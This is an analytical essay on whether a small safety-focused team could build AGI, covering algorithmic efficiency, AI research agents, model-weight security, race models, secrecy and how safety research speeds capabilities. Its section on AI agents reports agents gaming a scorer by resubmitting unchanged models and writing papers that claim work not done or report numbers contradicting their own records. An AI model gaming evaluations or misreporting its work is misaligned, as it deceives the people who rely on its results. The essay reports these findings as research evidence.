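Training methods improve every year, so developers can reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it halves about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year.

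The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tested the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 on small models and searched the literature for others. Together these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, while the method of Ho and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000 times. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation.

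The table shows how many years of the field's progress would make up for having a tenth or a hundredth of a rival's computing power, if the rival did not improve in the meantime.

| Estimate | Gain per year | To offset a tenth | To offset a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | at most 1.5× | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
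| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8× | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

The rival will keep improving too, and it can use every improvement that anyone publishes. To match the rival with a hundredth of its chips, a team would need to make discoveries worth three to eleven years of the whole field's progress and keep all of them secret. A high rate of progress makes this a little more plausible because it means there are large savings in compute to be found, but it also means that thousands of other people are finding them. The result from Gundlach and colleagues is worse for a small team than its place in the table suggests. If the best ideas show their value only in large training runs, a team with few chips may test one, see little benefit and discard it.

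### Do small teams have better ideas?

The best-known evidence on this is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It measured how disruptive a paper was with the score (a − b)/(a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite it together with its references, and c the number that cite only its references. The score is 1 if all these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite it alongside the older work, as they do with a paper that confirms or extends an existing theory.

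Disruption fell steadily with every additional team member. From teams of one to teams of 50, the typical disruption score dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Topic and study design explained only a small part of the drop. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, which makes it less likely that the cause is original people preferring small groups.

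Later researchers have found serious faults in the measure. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which lowers scores whether or not science has changed. When they repeated the analysis accounting for this, their results on team size conflicted with the original ones. Holst and colleagues showed in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically gets the highest score. They were criticizing a different study, on the decline of disruption over time, but this kind of database error could distort any use of the index.

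Even if the original finding holds, it only partly supports building AGI directly. A disruptive paper changes what others work on next, but a team that wants to build AGI also has to do the long work of making its new idea run at scale. On Wu's own evidence, large teams specialise in that kind of development. The finding therefore supports an institute that hands its ideas to others more than a team that builds alone.

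### AI agents as staff

A team of twelve is less limited by its size if AI agents can do the work of another hundred people. The most encouraging results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study conducted largely at Anthropic. The researchers gave agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up. Once a monitor approved its code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result, and all five agents could see one another's scores.

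The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising their own method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

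The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also tended to settle on methods already popular in the literature. For example, 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same basic technique. In 2.4% of cases they cheated, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The study does show that a small team can search for a remedy very cheaply once someone has built a good test for a fault.

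Agents do much worse on research questions that come without a ready-made test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of GPUs for each question. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, graded the results on a scale of one to six. They gave one of Claude's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

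The agents handled all the engineering without help, including rented machines that kept crashing, but their judgment was poor. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas early, based on small tests. When other AI tools reviewed their work and found serious flaws, the agents added caveats and carried on. They used less than half of their budgets. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, but the scores were so low that a modest bias would hardly have changed the outcome.

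A larger test with newer models had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, for 15 follow-up studies they would consider worth publishing and the conditions each must meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. The check is strict, since a paper fails if it fails any single item. GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity result, passing 11 times out of 15, but it also served as the judge, so its margin over the others deserves some suspicion. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that agents had limited success reproducing the ideas, experiments and papers of human researchers.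 That is weaker evidence, because an agent could depart from what the humans did and still do good work.

For now, agents can replace many of the engineers a small team would otherwise hire, but not the people who choose the problem and recognise a dead end. This suits a team with excellent judgment and few people, but it doesn't help the team catch up with companies that have better agents in-house. Using agents as heavily as the leading companies do is also expensive. A dozen researchers who each matched OpenAI's 90th-percentile user would together spend about $69 million over 250 working days at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't have to pay for its own models.

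The team would also depend on its rivals. In the test by Lee and colleagues, only three agents ever passed the integrity check, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. None of the agents that a team could download and run on its own machines, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, ever passed. So a team that wants the best agents has to rent them from the companies it hopes to overtake, send those companies its code and ideas, and trust them not to raise the price or end the contract. The team also could not run experiments that need a rival's unreleased models. For example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic has. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model.

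### Keeping the model from being stolen

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal weights. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough means |
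|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency in a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

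Yudkowsky's adequate level, where a government needs an unusual effort to succeed, corresponds roughly to SL4. A team of twelve would have to hold off a hundred professionals who work on nothing else for a year. Being small helps in two ways. The RAND researchers recommend limiting both the copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them, which is easier for a team that sells nothing than for a company with millions of customers. But the other defences cost about as much for twelve people as for twelve hundred, and guards and security engineers could easily outnumber the researchers. The team would probably also have to own its hardware, because Yudkowsky ruled out running AGI in a commercial cloud. At around $30,000 a chip, a cluster as large as the one that trained V3 would cost some $60 million before the building and the power supply.

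The RAND researchers judged that no one could yet reach SL5 and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Yudkowsky had already said he couldn't see how a project could get military-grade protection without putting itself in the hands of people he wouldn't trust to command it. A team that fears theft by a determined state may therefore have to choose between protection by another state and independence.

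Strict isolation also conflicts with the use of AI agents. A team can't use Claude or GPT from a server room with no outside connection, because those models run on their makers' machines. It could install open models in the room, but the open-model agents failed every integrity check in *Into the Unknown*.

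## How a lead becomes time for safety work

A stolen model would cost a careful team its lead, which is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. The team needs that time to pay the alignment tax, meaning the extra time, money or lost performance that making a system aligned costs its developer. In months, the team's margin is

margin = lead − extra time for alignment − time that leaks save rivals.

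Suppose a team is 12 months ahead and needs nine extra months to align its system. A departing employee tells a rival about one of the team's training methods, which the rival would otherwise have found four months later. The margin is now 12 − 9 − 4 = −1, so the rival finishes a month before the team does. To finish first, the team would have to cut its alignment work to less than eight months.

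This calculation assumes that the rival does no alignment work. If the rival spends three months on it, the team finishes two months ahead. Only work that has to wait for the finished system uses up the lead. If the team can do five of the nine months' work beforehand, for example by developing its tests on weaker models, it goes from finishing one month behind to finishing four months ahead. Each month of alignment work done early therefore helps the leader as much as an extra month of lead, and people who don't build AI systems themselves can do some of that work.

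Diverting computing power from capability research also delays a developer, though less than one might expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, a developer that puts half of its computing power into capability research gets through this period in 18 months. A developer that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the slower developer has more of it for the later work.

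The same arithmetic also explains why Yudkowsky was so strict about secrecy in 2017. If alignment takes a year, the least he expected, a one-year lead leaves no margin even without leaks, and a two-year lead leaves 12 months. He feared a leak that would cut a rival's remaining labour to a tenth. If the time fell in proportion, a rival with 24 months of work left would need only about two and a half, and the careful team would finish more than nine months too late.

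*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "lead". Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stop and still be ahead. Catch-up time is the one to use when calculating time for safety work, and it is often shorter. At the growth rates in Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would cover the leader's last six months of progress in about four and a half months, because it does the work with newer and larger clusters. It would be faster still if it learned from the leader. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, knowledge flows to the follower in proportion to the gap in capability, so the follower has more to copy when the leader pulls further ahead.

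### How long secrets last

The best regular measurement of how quickly others catch up compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average four months behind from January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch looked for the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

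The true gap is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's two figures accordingly would put the gap between eight months and a year.

The leads from individual breakthroughs fall in a similar range. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match the earlier GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited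 public information.

Even these dates depend on what counts as catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of summer 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks customers pay Anthropic for. Forecasts of the gap are also unreliable. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). General benchmarks don't measure dangerous cyber skills, so this doesn't refute Amodei, but it would worry anyone who planned to use nine months of a 12-month lead for safety work.

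*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites the speed with which R1 followed o1 as evidence that developers can't keep outsiders from working out how an advance was made. That holds for products on sale, but a team that practises direct construction may never sell anything, and if it keeps its model private, rivals don't get the help that a release would give them. A release shows every rival that an approach works, which is a good reason to spend money on it. It also lets them train on the model's answers, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, when about four billion were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

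These measurements also start too late, because they count from a model's public release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that had reached gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition, which it would not release for months. If OpenAI had also held o1 back for half a year, it would have kept its secret for ten months instead of four.

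However, methods can be stolen before any release, so a secret could last much less time than these gaps suggest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, lists 44 ways to obtain a developer's methods. The researchers consider methods harder to protect than weights, because a good idea is often short enough to pass on in a conversation. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that intrusions, insiders and real innovation by Chinese researchers are together at least as important to China's progress as copied outputs.

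The lead from a hidden idea might therefore last anywhere from a few days to several years, and the measured gaps can't narrow that range much. They are more useful for deciding whether to do alignment work before or after release. A company that released a powerful model and only then began nine months of alignment work would probably lose most or all of its lead before finishing.

A leaked idea also does less damage than leaked weights. A rival who copies the weights can use the model at once, but Epoch AI points out that a rival who understood a new method immediately would still need a training run of perhaps three months to use it.

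How much of a lead a leak erases also depends on where the lead came from. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier came mainly from more computing power, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, but that developers' own techniques could change the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to 61. A company with ten times its rivals' chips could probably stay ahead after such a technique leaked, but a dozen people whose only advantage was the technique would lose their whole lead.

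A month's lead also won't always have the same value. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* measures, in months, how far AI company employees' knowledge is ahead of the public's, and warns that two months of information could contain far more once progress speeds up. In Gan's baseline, the first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A six-month lead late in that climb would be an enormous lead in capability, but the team would also have much harder alignment problems to solve in those six months.

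### A model of the race

In practice, the time for alignment, which the sum treats as fixed, depends on how careful the leader chooses to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this choice, which depends on what the leader's rivals might do.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so the same level of precaution slows every team equally. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

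Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, that level is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. It would prefer that to letting the leader win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.1.

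Suppose complete safety takes ten months. The lead of 0.2 is then two months, but the leader can spend two and a half months on precautions. It has the extra half-month because the rival also fears a disaster and wouldn't overtake if that meant cutting its own precautions below half a month's worth. The simple sum leaves out this half-month because it is based on a rival with no such fear.

How much safety a given lead allows depends on how much the *second* team minds losing. If the rival's enmity were 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4. This makes Critch's complaint about pivotal acts precise. If a team's rivals believe it will destroy their chips when it wins, their enmity rises, and the team has to be less careful to stay ahead.

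The result changes when teams know less. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of x in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks.

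The table uses the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.8. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety, and when μ is high, skill mostly decides the race.

| Chance of disaster | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Two teams, μ = 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Five teams, μ = 3 | 25% | 40% | 47% |

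In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. The situation is much further from that now, because public indices rank every major model. A team that hides its progress today only moves the race from the case where all capabilities are public (the last column) towards the one where each team knows only its own (the middle column). With two teams, that halves the risk when skill matters most, but slightly raises it when skimping on safety gives a large advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

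Going from two teams to five increases the risk in every column of the table, at both values of μ. When all capabilities are known, the risk rises because the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 8, it drops from 1.7% with two teams to 0.7% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually help, and that splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

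### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements. This may be why later work reaches a different result on secrecy. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance over time. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slow pace, because a firm that can't see how far its rival has got has less reason to believe the rival is holding back. Secrecy may therefore make a race less dangerous when teams will never cooperate, but it may also break an agreement between teams that might.

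Fudenberg and Koh also find that a low risk of disaster lets racing go on forever, while a high risk rules it out. Making AI safer may therefore persuade more people to race. As an invented example, suppose a careful leader has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a rival stays out because its own chance would be 60%. The leader publishes a safety method that halves the rival's risk to 30%, and the rival now joins and wins half the time. The total risk rises from 5% to 17.5%. If the rival had been going to race anyway, publishing would have cut the total risk from 32.5% to 17.5%. Before sharing its method, the leader would need to know whether fear of disaster is keeping the rival out.

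In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and whoever arrives early tends to win most of a commercial prize. If the companies race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

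Most of the reduction comes from having more time to learn. In the baseline, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, and nine months cuts it to 46%. A leader could hope to get this benefit by using its lead to wait, although the model also includes a risk from running a dangerous system in the meantime. Doing more safety work without slowing down helps much less. If all three companies had to put a quarter of their computing power into safety while still racing, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

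One company can't get most of this benefit by slowing down alone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, to have no effect on speed, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each company with as much to gain from hurrying as before.

If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Each would also bear all the danger its research created, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. This result challenges the case for secrecy more than any other, but Gan notes that real publications come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The result also depends on every company publishing. A careful team that publishes alone gives up its lead while the others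 can keep theirs.

These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to put half of their computing power into research, so the model can't independently show that competition drives them. It does show how strong competition would have to be to produce that speed. At that speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the companies' disregard for harm to one another explain why they would forgo only about 0.75 points of that reduction, so competition has to account for the rest. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model reproduces the assumed speed.

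In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company adds a fixed amount of danger, the companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The old model gives largely the same result, so it matters whether careful builders attract competitors.

### Did safety-minded founders draw in rivals?

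In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that MIRI's plan foreseeably encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to enter the race, and left advocates of a pause struggling for attention and money. His main example is DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, came across the idea of AGI at a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. He co-founded the company in 2010, after Yudkowsky had made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai says he has been unable to find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction.

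Byrnes replied that Dai was mixing up Yudkowsky's attempt to build Friendly AI with his loud public claims that superintelligence was possible and dangerous. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other. The talk and the introduction were at most examples of the publicity, and the talk wasn't a warning, since Yudkowsky didn't yet believe in the danger in 2000. Byrnes would be surprised if Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had started the company partly to beat MIRI. He guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful, and points out that DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

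Byrnes has the better argument about DeepMind. People rarely start a company to beat a competitor they don't expect to produce anything, and Dai's evidence concerns what Legg heard and whom Yudkowsky knew. Another commenter found Dai's claim plausible but asked him for examples. Byrnes concedes that the publicity probably brought AGI closer. He has mixed feelings about the publicity because it also helped create the field of alignment, and because he thinks people should by default hear about threats to their lives. He also reminded Dai that in 2004 Dai had urged the institute to do more to highlight the dangers of unsafe AI.

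OpenAI is a better example for Dai, though the builder that provoked it would be DeepMind, not MIRI. In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that Hassabis had been trying to get the lead in resources that a careful project would need, and that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, then "started an openness fad and an arms race". He blamed Musk for wanting, in December 2015, to make even superhuman AI open-source. This is one critic's account, and he wasn't inside either company. But a well-funded laboratory with a visible lead would plausibly make other people want their own, including people who feared what it might do. Publicity about the danger could have contributed too, since a founder who had never heard of the danger would have had less reason to object to DeepMind's lead.

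Anthropic's founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI before they split off to form a second laboratory in 2021, so they didn't need MIRI's plan or warnings to bring them into the race. Yudkowsky had recommended something similar four years earlier, writing that with a lot of money he would try to get a serious project out of OpenAI by founding a separate organisation with the researchers who passed a screening. In the table, a split counts as an extra team. With enmity at 0.8, μ at 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 59% to 69%.

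The founders of a safety-focused company could answer that the race model treats every team as equally willing to take risks, whereas they are joining because they would be more careful than whoever would win without them. Suppose the existing companies have a 60% chance of causing a disaster, and a new competitor raises it to 70% by making them hurry. If the newcomer wins, the risk is 40%. If it wins with probability p, the total risk is 70% − 30% × p, so it has to win more than a third of the time to lower the risk overall. A new team with a 1% chance of reaching the frontier can't meet that condition if it makes the others hurry even slightly. A company that is already one of two or three leaders might, if it would still be that much more careful with a rival a few weeks behind.

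## How safety research can speed up capabilities

A safety team can bring AGI closer just by publishing its results. Most obviously, its methods can make models more useful. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to insult its users, so they are more likely to pay for it. Insights into how current networks work can suggest better designs for future ones. A safety benchmark, a standard test that scores models, can become a target that companies reach by making their models more capable. An impressive result can also attract researchers and investors to AI, even if the team meant it as a warning.

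Estimates of how much safety research speeds up capabilities rely on a few well-known cases and a lot of guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a team had kept its result private.

### Soares's two analogies

When MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private, Soares explained part of the reasoning with two examples from mathematics.

Interval arithmetic tracks errors in a calculation. The computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, and every operation returns bounds for its result. If the sides of a square room measure between 3.9 and 4.1 metres, its area is between 15.21 and 16.81 square metres. This makes calculations safer but no faster, so discovering it would not risk speeding up AI. Soares wrote that if MIRI's alignment work turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible.

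Soares thought a successful theory of alignment might open up new ways to build powerful AI, as probability theory did for machine learning, and that it would be very hard to predict which insights would do so. Probability theory can't itself pick out cat pictures, and a programmer can build a network that does without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning and still underlies how they think about their algorithms. He had used the same comparison in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) to argue for theory, because researchers without probability theory would lack the tools to understand modern AI. The two uses are consistent, since a theory that helps people understand AI systems will help them whatever they want to do with those systems.

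Soares added that this danger matters less if timelines are short. It took centuries to get from probability theory to image classifiers. If deep learning is already close to AGI, a new theory has little time to change how other people build AI, and most of its effect will come from what it can do for existing systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

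His point is a good one for theoretical work, but it shouldn't reassure a team whose results apply directly to current models, because a company can test a better way of training chatbots within weeks.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most debated case, because safety researchers did much of the early work and OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

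Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a step towards techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer too hard to judge alone. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that it's hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before someone has tried the basic solution, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also thought its commercial value was small so far, because models trained to imitate good answers do nearly as well. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up when they noticed their mistake. His "wild" guess was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

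Habryka found this very hard to believe just after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had as much effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF.

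Comparing two older OpenAI models gives a partial test of how much reinforcement learning improves a language model. According to a commenter, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was better by a real but modest amount. Another commenter found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in informal Turing tests, whereas ChatGPT seemed much better at conversation from its first day. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which could explain some of the difference between them.

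Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was notorious for its aggressive replies. He argued that if the writer Gwern had guessed correctly that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, then RLHF made the difference between a product that companies could sell and one they couldn't. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in a way that even older models without RLHF did not.

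Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed once they put numbers on their views. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most investment does. If RLHF accounts for half of that, its share is four to eight weeks.

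Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm. Christiano answered that developing something earlier is a real effect, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. He is right, but an earlier start helps the companies as well as the safety researchers. He also conceded that much of the follow-up work didn't succeed with the models of the time. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. This weakens his defence, since safety researchers gained little from a head start they couldn't yet use.

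He thought critics had a better case against the safety-minded people who helped train large language models in the first place. That criticism also applies to a team that wants to build its own AGI, because the team would have to train such models too.

### Induction heads and a rival to the transformer

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published work on induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that the next word is "Curie". The researchers argued that this mechanism explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

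In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used this finding to improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. A transformer compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the work. But state space models were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks closely related to the Anthropic work. In the induction head task, the model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it must look up the value paired with a letter, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2.

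The older state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably recall what had followed a given event or compare tokens that were far apart, and designed a new layer, H3, to do both. The last column of the table gives perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
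|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

This is a clear example of interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, leading to a better architecture. H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and a version with two ordinary attention layers beat it, with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so a developer willing to mix the two kinds of layer could get nearly the whole improvement without H3. The mixed H3 model also generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that advantage comes from state space models in general, not from induction heads. The largest model that Fu and colleagues trained had 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek's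 V3 uses for each token.

A later design called Hyena built on H3. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, quotes the Hyena paper's acknowledgement of "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". We can't tell from such an acknowledgement how much the research contributed.

One commenter under the case study knew of no real capability advance that had come from interpretability, and especially none that had lasted as models grew. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford counts the improved state space models among the field's successes, along with a record-setting image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus found in 2013 with a new method for analysing networks. Both can be right, because a better state space model doesn't necessarily help anyone build a better frontier model.

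Another commenter considered interpretability harmful on balance because any insight can serve either capabilities or alignment, and capabilities are easier to improve and have many more people trying to improve them. One reply was that another easy way to improve capabilities may add nothing if many already exist, while one workable approach to a hard problem could be very valuable. That would make the side effect on capabilities smaller than one would expect from the number of researchers. The critic also said that interpretability has done about as little for alignment as for capabilities, and recommended research aimed narrowly at models' values.

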